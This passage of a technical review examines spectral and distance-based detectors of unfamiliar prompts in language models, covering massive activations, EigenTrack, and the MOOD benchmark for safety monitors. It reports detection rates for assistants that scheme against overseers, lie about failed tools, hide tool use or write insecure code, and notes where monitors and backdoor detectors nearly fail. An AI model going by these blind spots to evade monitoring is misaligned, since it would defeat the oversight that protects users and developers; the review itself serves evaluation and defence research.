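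To test the cause, they removed what the feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B's first layer adds to the first token's vector. That vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85 percent to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages, and the dip in entropy disappeared only when they removed every stage.

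The units of these entropies are unclear because the text gives them in bits but the plots label them as normalised. For a 200-token prompt, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, or 14 if it is a fraction of the maximum entropy. In either case, the intervention is strong evidence that the first token causes the dip.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also interpret the dip as a phase in which the model compresses information. Their spectra do not establish this, because the inequality for s₁² holds even if every ordinary token keeps all its information, and entropy stayed high once the first token was no longer extreme. They found separately that simple classifiers work best on middle-layer vectors. This may support the interpretation, but it concerns the content of the vectors rather than the distribution of energy in the token matrix.

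### Where massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks, counting the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate blocks. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the extreme values appear in block 14, the feed-forward part of the seventh layer. They persist because the residual stream is a running sum and the following blocks add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller, until blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign.

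For a token that triggers the effect, the feed-forward part acts approximately as a quadratic amplifier:

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)².

Here h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λ_k is the gain for coordinate k. If the cosine between h and s rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the output grows 81-fold. Only a few coordinates have a very large gain, and they share nearly the same s, so they become extreme together in nearly fixed proportions. This explains why massive activations point in almost the same direction in different prompts. It also suggests that a prompt with several massive activations may still have only one dominant direction.

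Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, the model that Hill and colleagues used for their cipher test. The massive activation appears on the first token in layer 7, and its direction hardly changes in later layers or between inputs from different tasks. Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text token, so this stability does not come from a fixed first embedding. The single-layer finding does not apply to every model, since Sun and colleagues found two blocks in different layers for Qwen2.5 7B.

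Massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately. Sun and colleagues suppressed each of them without making the model worse at predicting text, and they removed massive activations while preserving the sinks by changing the normalisation. A nearly rank-one token matrix is therefore a by-product of common design choices and isn't necessary for good language modelling.

Sinks may also affect the spectrum by making attention outputs more alike. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) examines these outputs before they enter the residual stream. If every token puts half its attention on the first token, every output includes the first token's value vector multiplied by one half. Dropping the first row of the token matrix does not remove this shared component from the other rows.

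Their model of the effect assumes that the sink's value vector is about as long as any other. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks' value vectors as nearly zero, which would make the contribution small. In a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kim and colleagues found that a learned gate on the attention output raised the effective rank and weakened the sink-related directions. Such a gate can reduce the attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, so normal spectra may differ between models with and without one. Qwen3-Next uses such a gate.

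### Why the first token can hide a shift

Because attention only carries information forwards, two prompts that begin with the same token have the same first vector at every layer. In the small case above, two such prompts would have leading singular values between 100 and 100.25. Their first singular directions would each lie within about 4 degrees of the same line, so the cosine between them would be at least 0.99 after matching their signs. A detector based on these quantities could barely distinguish a familiar prompt from an unfamiliar one.

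A formatting difference can also be mistaken for distribution shift. If the reference prompts begin with a special start-of-text token and the new prompts lack it, that alone may change the leading direction or the length of the first vector.

Massive activations probably do not explain the two shared directions in the regression models, because Hill and colleagues took the vectors just before the readout, where the final normalisation in such models normally gives all rows similar lengths. In the cipher test, they found larger leading singular values for the rare shift. Those values would have been almost equal if both sets of prompts began with the same token and a massive activation dominated the matrix. The measurement therefore probably came from a layer where no massive activation dominated, perhaps the last.

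### Length and layer

Prompt length caps the rank of a token matrix. It also affects the spectrum below that cap, because adding ordinary tokens reduces a massive activation's share of the energy. With 1,000 perpendicular rows of length 1 instead of fifty, the long row's share falls from 99.5 to 91 percent and the effective rank rises from 1.05 to 2.5. A longer prompt can therefore have a flatter spectrum even if its text is just as familiar.

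Researchers can easily match prompt lengths by shortening the activation matrix after running the model. With left-to-right attention, the first 100 rows for a 200-token prompt are the same as if the prompt had stopped there. But 100 tokens cover fewer words if the text contains typos or is in a language that the tokenizer handles poorly.

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tests models on deciding how one sentence relates to another in African languages, and adjusts statistically for the number of tokens, the splitting of words and a small model's confidence. It converts each measurement to its rank, removes what these three factors can predict, and correlates the remainders. It also corrects for testing 27 features, because even if all of them were useless, one or two would on average pass a 5 percent significance test.

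The choice of layer can change the spectrum more than any plausible shift in the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the low-entropy phase between roughly 20 and 85 percent of a model's depth. Towards the end of the model, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow longer, and the first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times their length to less than 10 times. Studies of the middle layers and the last layer can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prompts.

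Results at different layers aren't independent, because each layer starts from the previous one's vectors. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that, in sixteen language models from four families, the accumulated residual stream is more repetitive from layer to layer than it would be if each layer's update were perpendicular to the others. Agreement between neighbouring layers therefore adds little evidence, but a pattern confined to a few layers is still worth reporting.

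### Coordinates with unusually large variance

Some coordinates are consistently larger than the rest across many tokens, but smaller than massive activations. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) calls these "channel-wise outliers" and distinguishes them from "massive spikes", which are extreme and rare.

If such a coordinate has nearly the same value for every token, it mainly shifts the mean row, and centring removes it. If it varies a lot between tokens, centring does not remove that variation. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The first has 100 of the 199 units of variance, and the effective rank is about 20 instead of 100. Dropping the first token would not change this, because the large variance comes from all the tokens.

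Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the imbalance. The standard deviations should come from the reference prompts, since using each prompt's own would also erase any shift that makes a coordinate more variable. Kim and colleagues standardise each coordinate within each sample, which suits their question about relations between tokens but would hide this kind of shift. Unlike the ordinary spectrum, the spectrum after rescaling depends on the coordinate axes.

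### Languages, code, mathematics and registers

Most language models have trained on both program code and English prose. If the two give different spectra, a detector could separate them without detecting anything unfamiliar to the model. There is little evidence on how large such differences are.

Guda used 84 prompts in English, Romance and East Asian languages, program code, formal mathematics and unusual registers such as patent applications and cooking-show transcripts. The main analysis pools them into one cloud of vectors, one per prompt. Each of the eight kinds of text has about ten prompts, which is too few to estimate its spectrum reliably.

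Guda's other prompt sets give clearer evidence that the choice of prompts matters. In ten instruction-tuned models, the directions along which prompts differed most had a participation ratio of 4.0 for questions with one-token answers and 13.6 for story openings for the model to continue. The first set contained only 14 questions, each in 16 wordings, whereas every story opening was different, so the higher ratio may reflect the variety of the prompts as much as the type of task.

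*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) compares kinds of text at equal length. It uses United Nations documents in six languages, each cut to 2,000 tokens, along with program code and English text on several subjects. Its graph-based spectrum spreads over substantially more components for language and code than for artificial number sequences. The comparison is preliminary and does not establish a meaningful order among languages, types of code or English subjects. The graph-based spectrum also differs from the singular values of a token matrix, so the result may not apply to them.

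Differences in vocabulary alone can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. Ordinary text contains thousands of different nouns but only a few dozen prepositions. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that, in Qwen3-8B, the difference in intrinsic dimension between nouns and prepositions reversed once both had equally varied vocabularies. Unfamiliar text often has an unusual vocabulary too, so a fair comparison with familiar text has to account for how often each repeats words.

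By contrast, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very similar entropy patterns for code, prose and mathematics. In the middle layers, we can't infer much about the text from this similarity, because when a massive activation dominates, the entropy of the whole matrix is close to zero for any text, even if the ordinary tokens differ greatly.

### Differences between models and differences between prompts

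A model's training settings also affect its spectrum. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They varied the amount of training text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate, and computed the effective rank of the last token's final-layer vectors across many texts.

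Models with a higher effective rank had a higher loss on a separate collection of program code, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But both quantities depend on how the models were built and trained. Controlling for the training settings reduced the correlation to 0.12, which is not statistically significant. With 108 models, the uncertainty range is about −0.1 to 0.3, so a modest relation remains possible.

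They also tested whether adding effective rank improves a prediction of loss based on model size, compute and the number of training tokens. On models held out from the fit, it lowered the explained variance by 0.009, making the predictions very slightly worse. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on the code much better.

One of the adjustments gave a different result. After adjustment with a scaling law, a standard formula that predicts loss from model size and training tokens, the correlation between effective rank and the remaining loss was still 0.80. A simple linear adjustment for the same two quantities reduced it to 0.002. The formula may fit such small models poorly and leave some of the effect of size in the remaining loss. The code was also at least partly familiar, because the models trained on the Pile, which includes program code.

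Spectral detectors compare prompts within one model, so these results do not refute them. Suppose one model has an effective rank of 20 on familiar prompts and 26 on unfamiliar ones, while another has 40 and 46, and both models have the same average loss. Effective rank would not predict which model is better, but within each model it would separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. A cutoff of 30, however, would miss every unfamiliar prompt in the first model and flag every familiar one in the second. The study is therefore evidence against universal cutoffs and using effective rank to choose the more robust model.

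### Controls for a study of shift

A sound study should compute the spectrum with and without the first token, and do the same for any other massive activations, which can also occur on punctuation and special tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* is a good example. It repeats its measurements on every model without the first position, with token lengths normalised, and without the strongest principal component. One model had seemed to be an exception to the general pattern but fitted it under all three controls.

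The study should also state whether it centred the matrix. Familiar and unfamiliar prompts should match in length, topic and, where possible, variety of vocabulary. Results for every layer would show whether an effect is general or depends on a convenient choice of layer.

The main studies of shift have used some of these controls:

| Study | Controls it used | Influences that remain |
|---|---|---|
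| Hill and colleagues, regression | Same number of rows in every prompt; a control model trained on the full space | First token included; no centring; only the vectors before the readout |
| Hill and colleagues, ciphers | Same task and prompt format | Possible difference in token count; layer not named |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, shuffled text | 1,024 tokens per text; same words; every layer | Loss of grammar and meaning as well as familiarity |
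| Jin and colleagues, conflicting context | Same questions; only the last token | Coordinates with unusually large values |
| Ruppik and colleagues, fine-tuning | Same texts before and after fine-tuning | Only the last layer |

Massive activations are also unlikely to have affected the shuffling result much, because an intrinsic-dimension estimate averages over the neighbourhoods of all the tokens, and one distant vector among 1,024 has little influence. Differences in length and topic are least likely to have affected the regression result, because Hill and colleagues generated all the prompts themselves, but the analysis would be easy to repeat with centred matrices and at every layer.

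Researchers also need to recompute the reference after fine-tuning. Guda compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on the same questions, using the directions along which the prompts differed most. The average similarity between wordings of the same question exceeded that between different questions by 0.47 to 1.35 standard deviations in the base models and by 1.55 to 1.91 in the tuned models. A cutoff set on a base model's prompts could therefore be wrong for its tuned version.

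## How accurately do spectral detectors flag unfamiliar prompts?

EigenTrack, the detector built by Ettori and colleagues, separates everyday questions from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.924 for LLaMA 7B and 0.948 for Qwen 7B. Its classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of question. A simple cosine distance, which used no such labels, reached 0.920 for LLaMA 7B. These results show that activations differ between these two kinds of text, but not that a spectral detector would recognise unfamiliar prompts in general.

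### From activations to an alarm

EigenTrack monitors a model as it generates an answer. For each new token, it joins the activations from several layers into one vector. It then stacks the vectors from a sliding window of the most recent N tokens into a matrix. With a model width of 4,096, eight layers and a window of 50 tokens, the matrix has 50 rows and 32,768 columns.

A truncated singular value decomposition, which computes only the largest singular values, gives the eigenvalues

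λ_i = s_i² / N.

EigenTrack turns these eigenvalues into 22 features, including the sum of the five largest, the ratios between neighbouring eigenvalues, their entropy, variance and skewness, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise.

The features from successive windows go into a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The most accurate version is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates its summary h by

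h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ c_t.

Here c_t is a candidate summary computed from the new features and the old summary, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the entries of z_t lie between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old value, so the network can ignore a brief fluctuation and still respond to a lasting change. The summary has only 16 numbers, according to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a master's thesis that describes the system in more detail. A final layer converts the summary into the probability that something is wrong.

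EigenTrack computes all 22 of its features from eigenvalues, so it does not use the singular directions, including the shared ones that Hill and colleagues found in familiar prompts. Some features, such as the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, depend on the length of the vectors.

If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, they contribute 100 times as much energy to the joint matrix. The published description of the method includes no rescaling step, so the spectrum may mostly reflect the layers with the longest vectors. These also may not be residual-stream vectors, because Ettori and colleagues call them hidden activations in most places but feed-forward activations in a diagram caption.

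### Results and running cost

The table gives the GRU's AUROC for each model, using all 22 features or only three. LLaVA also takes images as input.

| Model | Legal or everyday: all features | Best three | Worst three | Hallucination: all features | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.666 | 0.842 | 0.774 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.693 | 0.861 | 0.779 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.924 | 0.807 | 0.724 | 0.894 | 0.789 |
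| Qwen 1.8B | 0.872 | 0.800 | 0.673 | 0.824 | 0.780 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.948 | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.906 | 0.791 | 0.707 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.958 | 0.826 | 0.757 | 0.941 | 0.828 |

Ettori and colleagues trained classifiers on all 1,540 possible sets of three features. The best sets usually included the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them or the divergence from the Marchenko–Pastur law. When the full detector for LLaMA 7B scores one legal and one everyday question, it gives the wrong question the higher score in 7.6 percent of pairs. With the best three features, this rises to 19.3 percent. These error rates suggest that a small set of features is not sufficient, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

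The hallucination test used passages from the HaluEval benchmark. Each passage came with either its own question or an unrelated one written by another language model. The researchers treated answers to the matching questions as factual and answers to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and used an additional model to check the answers. The detector could therefore score well by identifying questions that don't fit the passage, which is a property of the prompt, without identifying false answers.

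EigenTrack adds little computation. The decomposition takes roughly N²D operations, where D is the number of columns. For the 50-row matrix above, this is about 82 million operations, compared with about 14 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model to process one token. Ettori measured a delay of less than 10 milliseconds with windows of 25 to 50 tokens.

In the hallucination test, EigenTrack's AUROC started near 0.5, rose most between 8 and 16 generated tokens, and levelled off after about 32. EigenTrack might therefore stop a bad answer early, but these results don't show that it can flag a prompt before the answer begins. Hill and colleagues' Gaussian test can run before then because it needs only the prompt's vectors.

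### Unfamiliar questions or legal questions?

The everyday questions came from WebQuestions and the legal ones from EurLex. Ettori and colleagues state that the EurLex questions were not in the models' pretraining data, but give no evidence. EurLex is better known as a collection of European Union laws, and they don't explain how they obtained the questions. The Union publishes its laws online, so web text used to train models probably includes many of them. Repeating the test with an OLMo model would help, because researchers can search its training data for the laws and the questions.

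The classifier might have learned to recognise legal questions rather than unfamiliar prompts, even if every legal question were new to the model. Legal and everyday questions differ in vocabulary, sentence length and the kind of answer they need. An everyday question often needs only a name or a date, while a legal answer might reach the 128-token limit. A recurrent network that reads a series of windows could use this difference in answer length, and the published results do not include a control for it.

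Another problem is that LLaVA's score, the highest in the table, may reflect the difference between two tasks. Ettori and colleagues write that they paired the same questions with images, but Ettori says in the thesis that LLaVA described an image in the familiar cases and answered a legal question in the unfamiliar ones.

A better test would use topics absent from the classifier's training. For example, a classifier trained on everyday and legal questions could be tested on unfamiliar questions about chemistry and familiar questions about cooking. If it flagged both, it would be detecting a change of topic, and if it flagged neither, it would probably have learned something specific to law.

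### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. An unsupervised detector has only familiar examples, or none, so it flags prompts that depart from the usual pattern. Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar prompts that will matter most, so a supervised detector has to generalise beyond the kinds they have collected.

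A classifier that detects one unfamiliar kind of bad behaviour can miss another almost entirely. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026) trained safety classifiers on six kinds of bad behaviour by AI assistants and tested them on a seventh. After this training, a classifier built on Gemma 2 2B caught 70.2 percent of conversations in which the assistant schemed against its overseers, up from 14.4 percent, but it caught only 0.3 percent when the held-out kind was insecure code.

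Ettori and colleagues compared EigenTrack with four unsupervised scores on the legal questions:

| Method | Trained on legal examples | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | Yes | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Cosine distance | No | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| ODIN | No | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Energy score | No | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| Maximum probability | No | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

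Cosine distance measures how far an activation vector's direction is from familiar directions. Maximum probability is the probability the model assigns to its most likely output. ODIN also uses this probability, but first rescales the logits and slightly changes the input to separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. The energy score combines all the logits z_i into −ln Σ exp(z_i), which is lower when the model strongly favours some outputs. This score is different from the autoencoder score of the same name.

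EigenTrack has a clear advantage over all four other methods only in the smallest model. For LLaMA 7B, its AUROC is 0.003 higher than ODIN's and 0.004 higher than cosine distance's. Ettori and colleagues do not give the number of test questions or a margin of error. If they used 500 questions of each kind, an AUROC near 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.009. Testing methods on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.004 would still be weak evidence that EigenTrack is better.

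The most useful missing baseline is a linear classifier trained on each answer's average activation vector, with the same labels. It would need less compute than EigenTrack and might well be more accurate, because it could use the directions that the eigenvalues leave out.

### Towards random noise or away from it?

Ettori and colleagues attribute their results to a loss of structure. They argue that a few strong eigenvalues stand out from the noise on familiar input, but that these eigenvalues weaken and the spectrum moves towards the Marchenko–Pastur law on unfamiliar input or during a hallucination.

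Ettori's thesis repeats this account in the EigenTrack chapter but gives the opposite one in its review of earlier work. In the review, familiar input follows the law, and unfamiliar input adds correlations that push eigenvalues beyond the law's upper edge. The EigenTrack chapter is inconsistent with itself, because its theoretical part attributes correlated, low-rank disturbances to unfamiliar input, which would also move the spectrum away from noise.

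The published plots support the first account for hallucinations. In these plots, LLaMA 3B generates 80 tokens, and the hallucinated answers have higher entropy and diverge less from the law. There are no such plots for the legal questions.

Hallucinated answers also had a larger sum of leading eigenvalues, which Ettori and colleagues describe as variance concentrating in a few directions. An increase in total energy could explain both this larger sum and the higher entropy, which otherwise seem to conflict. For example, if the eigenvalues change from (50, 10, 5, 5) to (60, 30, 30, 30), the sum of the first two rises from 60 to 90, while their share of the total energy falls from 86 to 60 percent. The activation vectors may therefore simply have been longer in the hallucinated answers. Hill and colleagues' orthogonal prompts also had larger and flatter spectra than familiar prompts. Dividing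 the eigenvalues by their total before computing any features would show how well the detector works without information about length.

RankFeat, a spectral detector for image classifiers that Song and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the part of an image's feature matrix that lies along the first singular direction, then scores what remains. It does this because unfamiliar images tended to have an unusually large first singular value. Ettori describes RankFeat as a measure of effective rank, but the RankFeat paper's subtitle refers to removing a rank-one feature.

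A supervised classifier can succeed even if the theory behind its features predicts the wrong direction, because it learns from the labels whether high values indicate familiar or unfamiliar prompts. For an unsupervised detector, the designer must choose the direction in advance. If the designer chooses wrongly, a score that would have had an AUROC of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.1 instead.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the energy score in language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.25 for one model and 0.20 for another, so reversing it would have given 0.75 and 0.80. This happened because the option scores were already normalised probabilities, so their combined energy measured how much probability the model gave to all the options together rather than how clearly it preferred one.

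### Distance scores

Distance-based detectors usually need only familiar examples. The benchmark by Feng and colleagues, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests how much such a detector adds to a safety classifier. To make sure that the test cases were new, they trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of conversations that left out seven kinds of bad behaviour. For the distance score, they fitted a mean and covariance matrix to the vectors of safe conversations, taking the last token's vector from the final hidden layer. The combined score was

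S = S_classifier + λ · S_distance.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice did not depend on the test cases. They then set the threshold to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged using Gemma 2 9B. It also includes perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model trained on safe conversations.

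| Conversations | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
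| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Average of the eight rows above | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 |

Mahalanobis distance improves detection of all seven new kinds of bad behaviour, raising the average from 31.3 to 38.1 percent, but three remain almost undetected. Perplexity works better for flattery because many of the words are surprising. When an assistant lies about a failed tool, only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

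The distance score flagged 98.4 percent of the Swahili conversations, which were translations of harmless ones from the familiar set. That is a serious fault in a safety monitor, although the conversations did differ from the score's reference data. Gemma's pretraining data probably included Swahili, so the flags aren't evidence that the language was new to the model. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, false alarms fell to 7.6 percent and average detection stayed at 44.8 percent.

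The distance score also depended on supervised training, though not on examples of the unfamiliar behaviour. It used vectors from the safety classifier, which had been trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. With last-token vectors from the original Gemma model instead, average detection was 39.4 percent, hardly better than with the classifier alone.

Feng and colleagues examined these vectors in a classifier built on Qwen2.5-32B and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The distance score helped most with conversations far from this line, as expected of a measure that gives the most weight to directions in which the reference data vary little.

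Adding the distance score to the Gemma classifier helped more when the permitted false-alarm rate was higher. At 0.5 percent, it raised average detection from 33.7 to 34.9 percent, and at 2 percent, from 44.1 to 56.3 percent. At 1 percent, the same comparison gives 43.1 percent detection while the main results give 44.8 percent, so small differences in this benchmark deserve little weight.

Nearest-neighbour methods do not assume that familiar data form one oval cloud, so they can flag a vector that lies between two clusters of familiar examples. The local outlier factor compares the density of examples around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a gap that is normal in a sparse region does not count as an anomaly.

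*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares the local outlier factor with Mahalanobis distance and several other scores in models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Similarly, none of the 19 algorithms in *NLP-ADBench*, which covers text in general, was the best on all eight data sets.

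Distance-based detection can also fail almost completely. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC above 0.94 when the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well, but it was close to chance in a harder case where the backdoor still worked reliably. A method that did not depend on activation patterns detected that backdoor almost perfectly.

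Another approach measures how a vector changes from layer to layer instead of measuring it at one point. Wang and colleagues used this approach in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) because very different maths problems can have the same answer, so their final vectors may be close together even if they changed differently through the layers. EigenTrack also measures change, but from one token to the next.

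### Is a spectrum better than a distance?

No study seems to compare the two kinds of score on unfamiliar prompts using the same activations and labels. The closest comparison is in *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), which tested whether a model's answer was supported by the documents retrieved for it. It used 2,000 examples per data set, half of them with documents that contradicted the answer.

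LatentAudit averages the activation vectors of the most important answer tokens, converts the documents into a vector of the same size, and computes the Mahalanobis distance between the two vectors. It used 200 labelled examples to fit the conversion, estimate the covariance matrix and choose a threshold. INSIDE, a detector that uses eigenvalues of hidden states, was trained on the same examples.

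| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentAudit (distance) | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.925 |
| INSIDE (eigenvalues) | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| SAPLMA (linear classifier on the last-layer state) | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.870 |

Distance consistently leads by 0.03 to 0.04 in these AUROCs, but the methods used different information. LatentAudit compares the answer directly with the documents, while the eigenvalue features describe only the model's hidden states. An eigenvalue method that also used the document vectors might close the gap. LatentAudit's accuracy must also depend partly on how it adjusts the covariance matrix, because 200 examples are far fewer than Llama 3 8B's 4,096 dimensions.

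The test with contradictory documents was also fairly easy. In a harder version, some documents were on the right topic but only partly supported the answer. LatentAudit separated these cases from well-supported answers with an AUROC of 0.836 for Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

To detect backdoors, *DUP* (2025) combines Mahalanobis distances from selected layers with a spectral score for changes between consecutive layers, after putting the two on a common scale. Testing whether the spectral score adds anything would require comparing the combination with each score alone.

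A fair test on unfamiliar prompts would use the same layers and tokens for every method. One round would fit each method on familiar examples only, and another would train the same kind of small classifier on each method's features, using the same labels. The test should also include vector length as a baseline, since EigenTrack's eigenvalues and many distance scores depend on it.

### How many alarms would be correct?

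Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar prompts are rare. Suppose 1 percent of prompts are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts. This is close to what Hill and colleagues achieved in the regression model. Out of 10,000 prompts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
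| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, or about 14 percent. Still, an alarm raises the chance that a prompt is unfamiliar from 1 to 14 percent. That may be enough to justify a second check that uses more compute, but a system that refused every flagged prompt would reject about six ordinary prompts for each unfamiliar one.

A stricter threshold makes the alarms more reliable but misses more cases. EigenTrack's published AUROC of 0.924 does not determine this trade-off, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that scores for familiar and unfamiliar prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread. The detector would then catch about 65 percent of unfamiliar prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 38 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If 1 percent of prompts were unfamiliar, about 12 percent of alarms would be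 correct at the 5 percent false-alarm rate and 28 percent at the 1 percent rate.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher in use than in testing, because ordinary traffic changes. For example, a detector might screen 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe (split equally among the eight unsafe groups in the MOOD results), 200 are harmless but in Swahili, and 9,700 resemble the reference data. At the detection rates that Feng and colleagues measured, the Mahalanobis version would raise about 45 correct alarms, 97 false ones from familiar conversations and 197 false ones from the Swahili conversations, so only 13 percent of its alarms would be correct. Including 20 Swahili examples in the reference data would raise that figure to about 29 percent. Regularly adding harmless cases to the reference data can therefore matter more than a small improvement in AUROC.

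### Unusual prompts and wrong answers

A model may still answer correctly when a detector rightly flags a prompt as unfamiliar. Saeed and colleagues averaged each input's final-layer vectors over its tokens and measured how far that average lay from its nearest neighbours among familiar inputs. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on ten shifted sets of questions and tasks. Distance alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Scores computed from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options reached about 0.75 and 0.80.

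Distance failed because unfamiliar tasks were not always hard. After fine-tuning, the larger model answered 91.4 percent of familiar questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.3 percent when sorting banking requests into 77 categories, but only to 86.2 percent on another set of requests, half of which fitted none of the named categories. Some general-knowledge questions resembled familiar ones, but the models answered them wrongly with high confidence.

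Adding distance to a learned risk score made it worse at keeping errors below a set limit. The score was used to determine when the model should decline to answer. Out of 81 tests per model, the number in which errors exceeded the limit rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. The score was trained on two other shifted data sets, where distant inputs tended to get wrong answers, but this pattern did not hold elsewhere.

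The researchers also removed the correct answer from the options for some familiar questions. The distance score did not change, because it was computed only from the question's text. A spectrum, or a distance computed from the whole prompt, might change when the correct answer is missing, but a detector would have to distinguish this from harmless changes, such as reordering the options.

The EigenTrack results don't settle whether a spectral detector's flags predict errors, because its classifiers for legal questions and for hallucinations were trained on different labels. A direct test would measure how well the legal-question classifier's score separates right answers from wrong ones within the legal questions and, separately, within the everyday ones. Pooling the two groups could give a high AUROC merely because the model makes more mistakes about law. An AUROC near 0.5 within each group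 would mean that the detector identifies the kind of question but not which answers are likely to be wrong.
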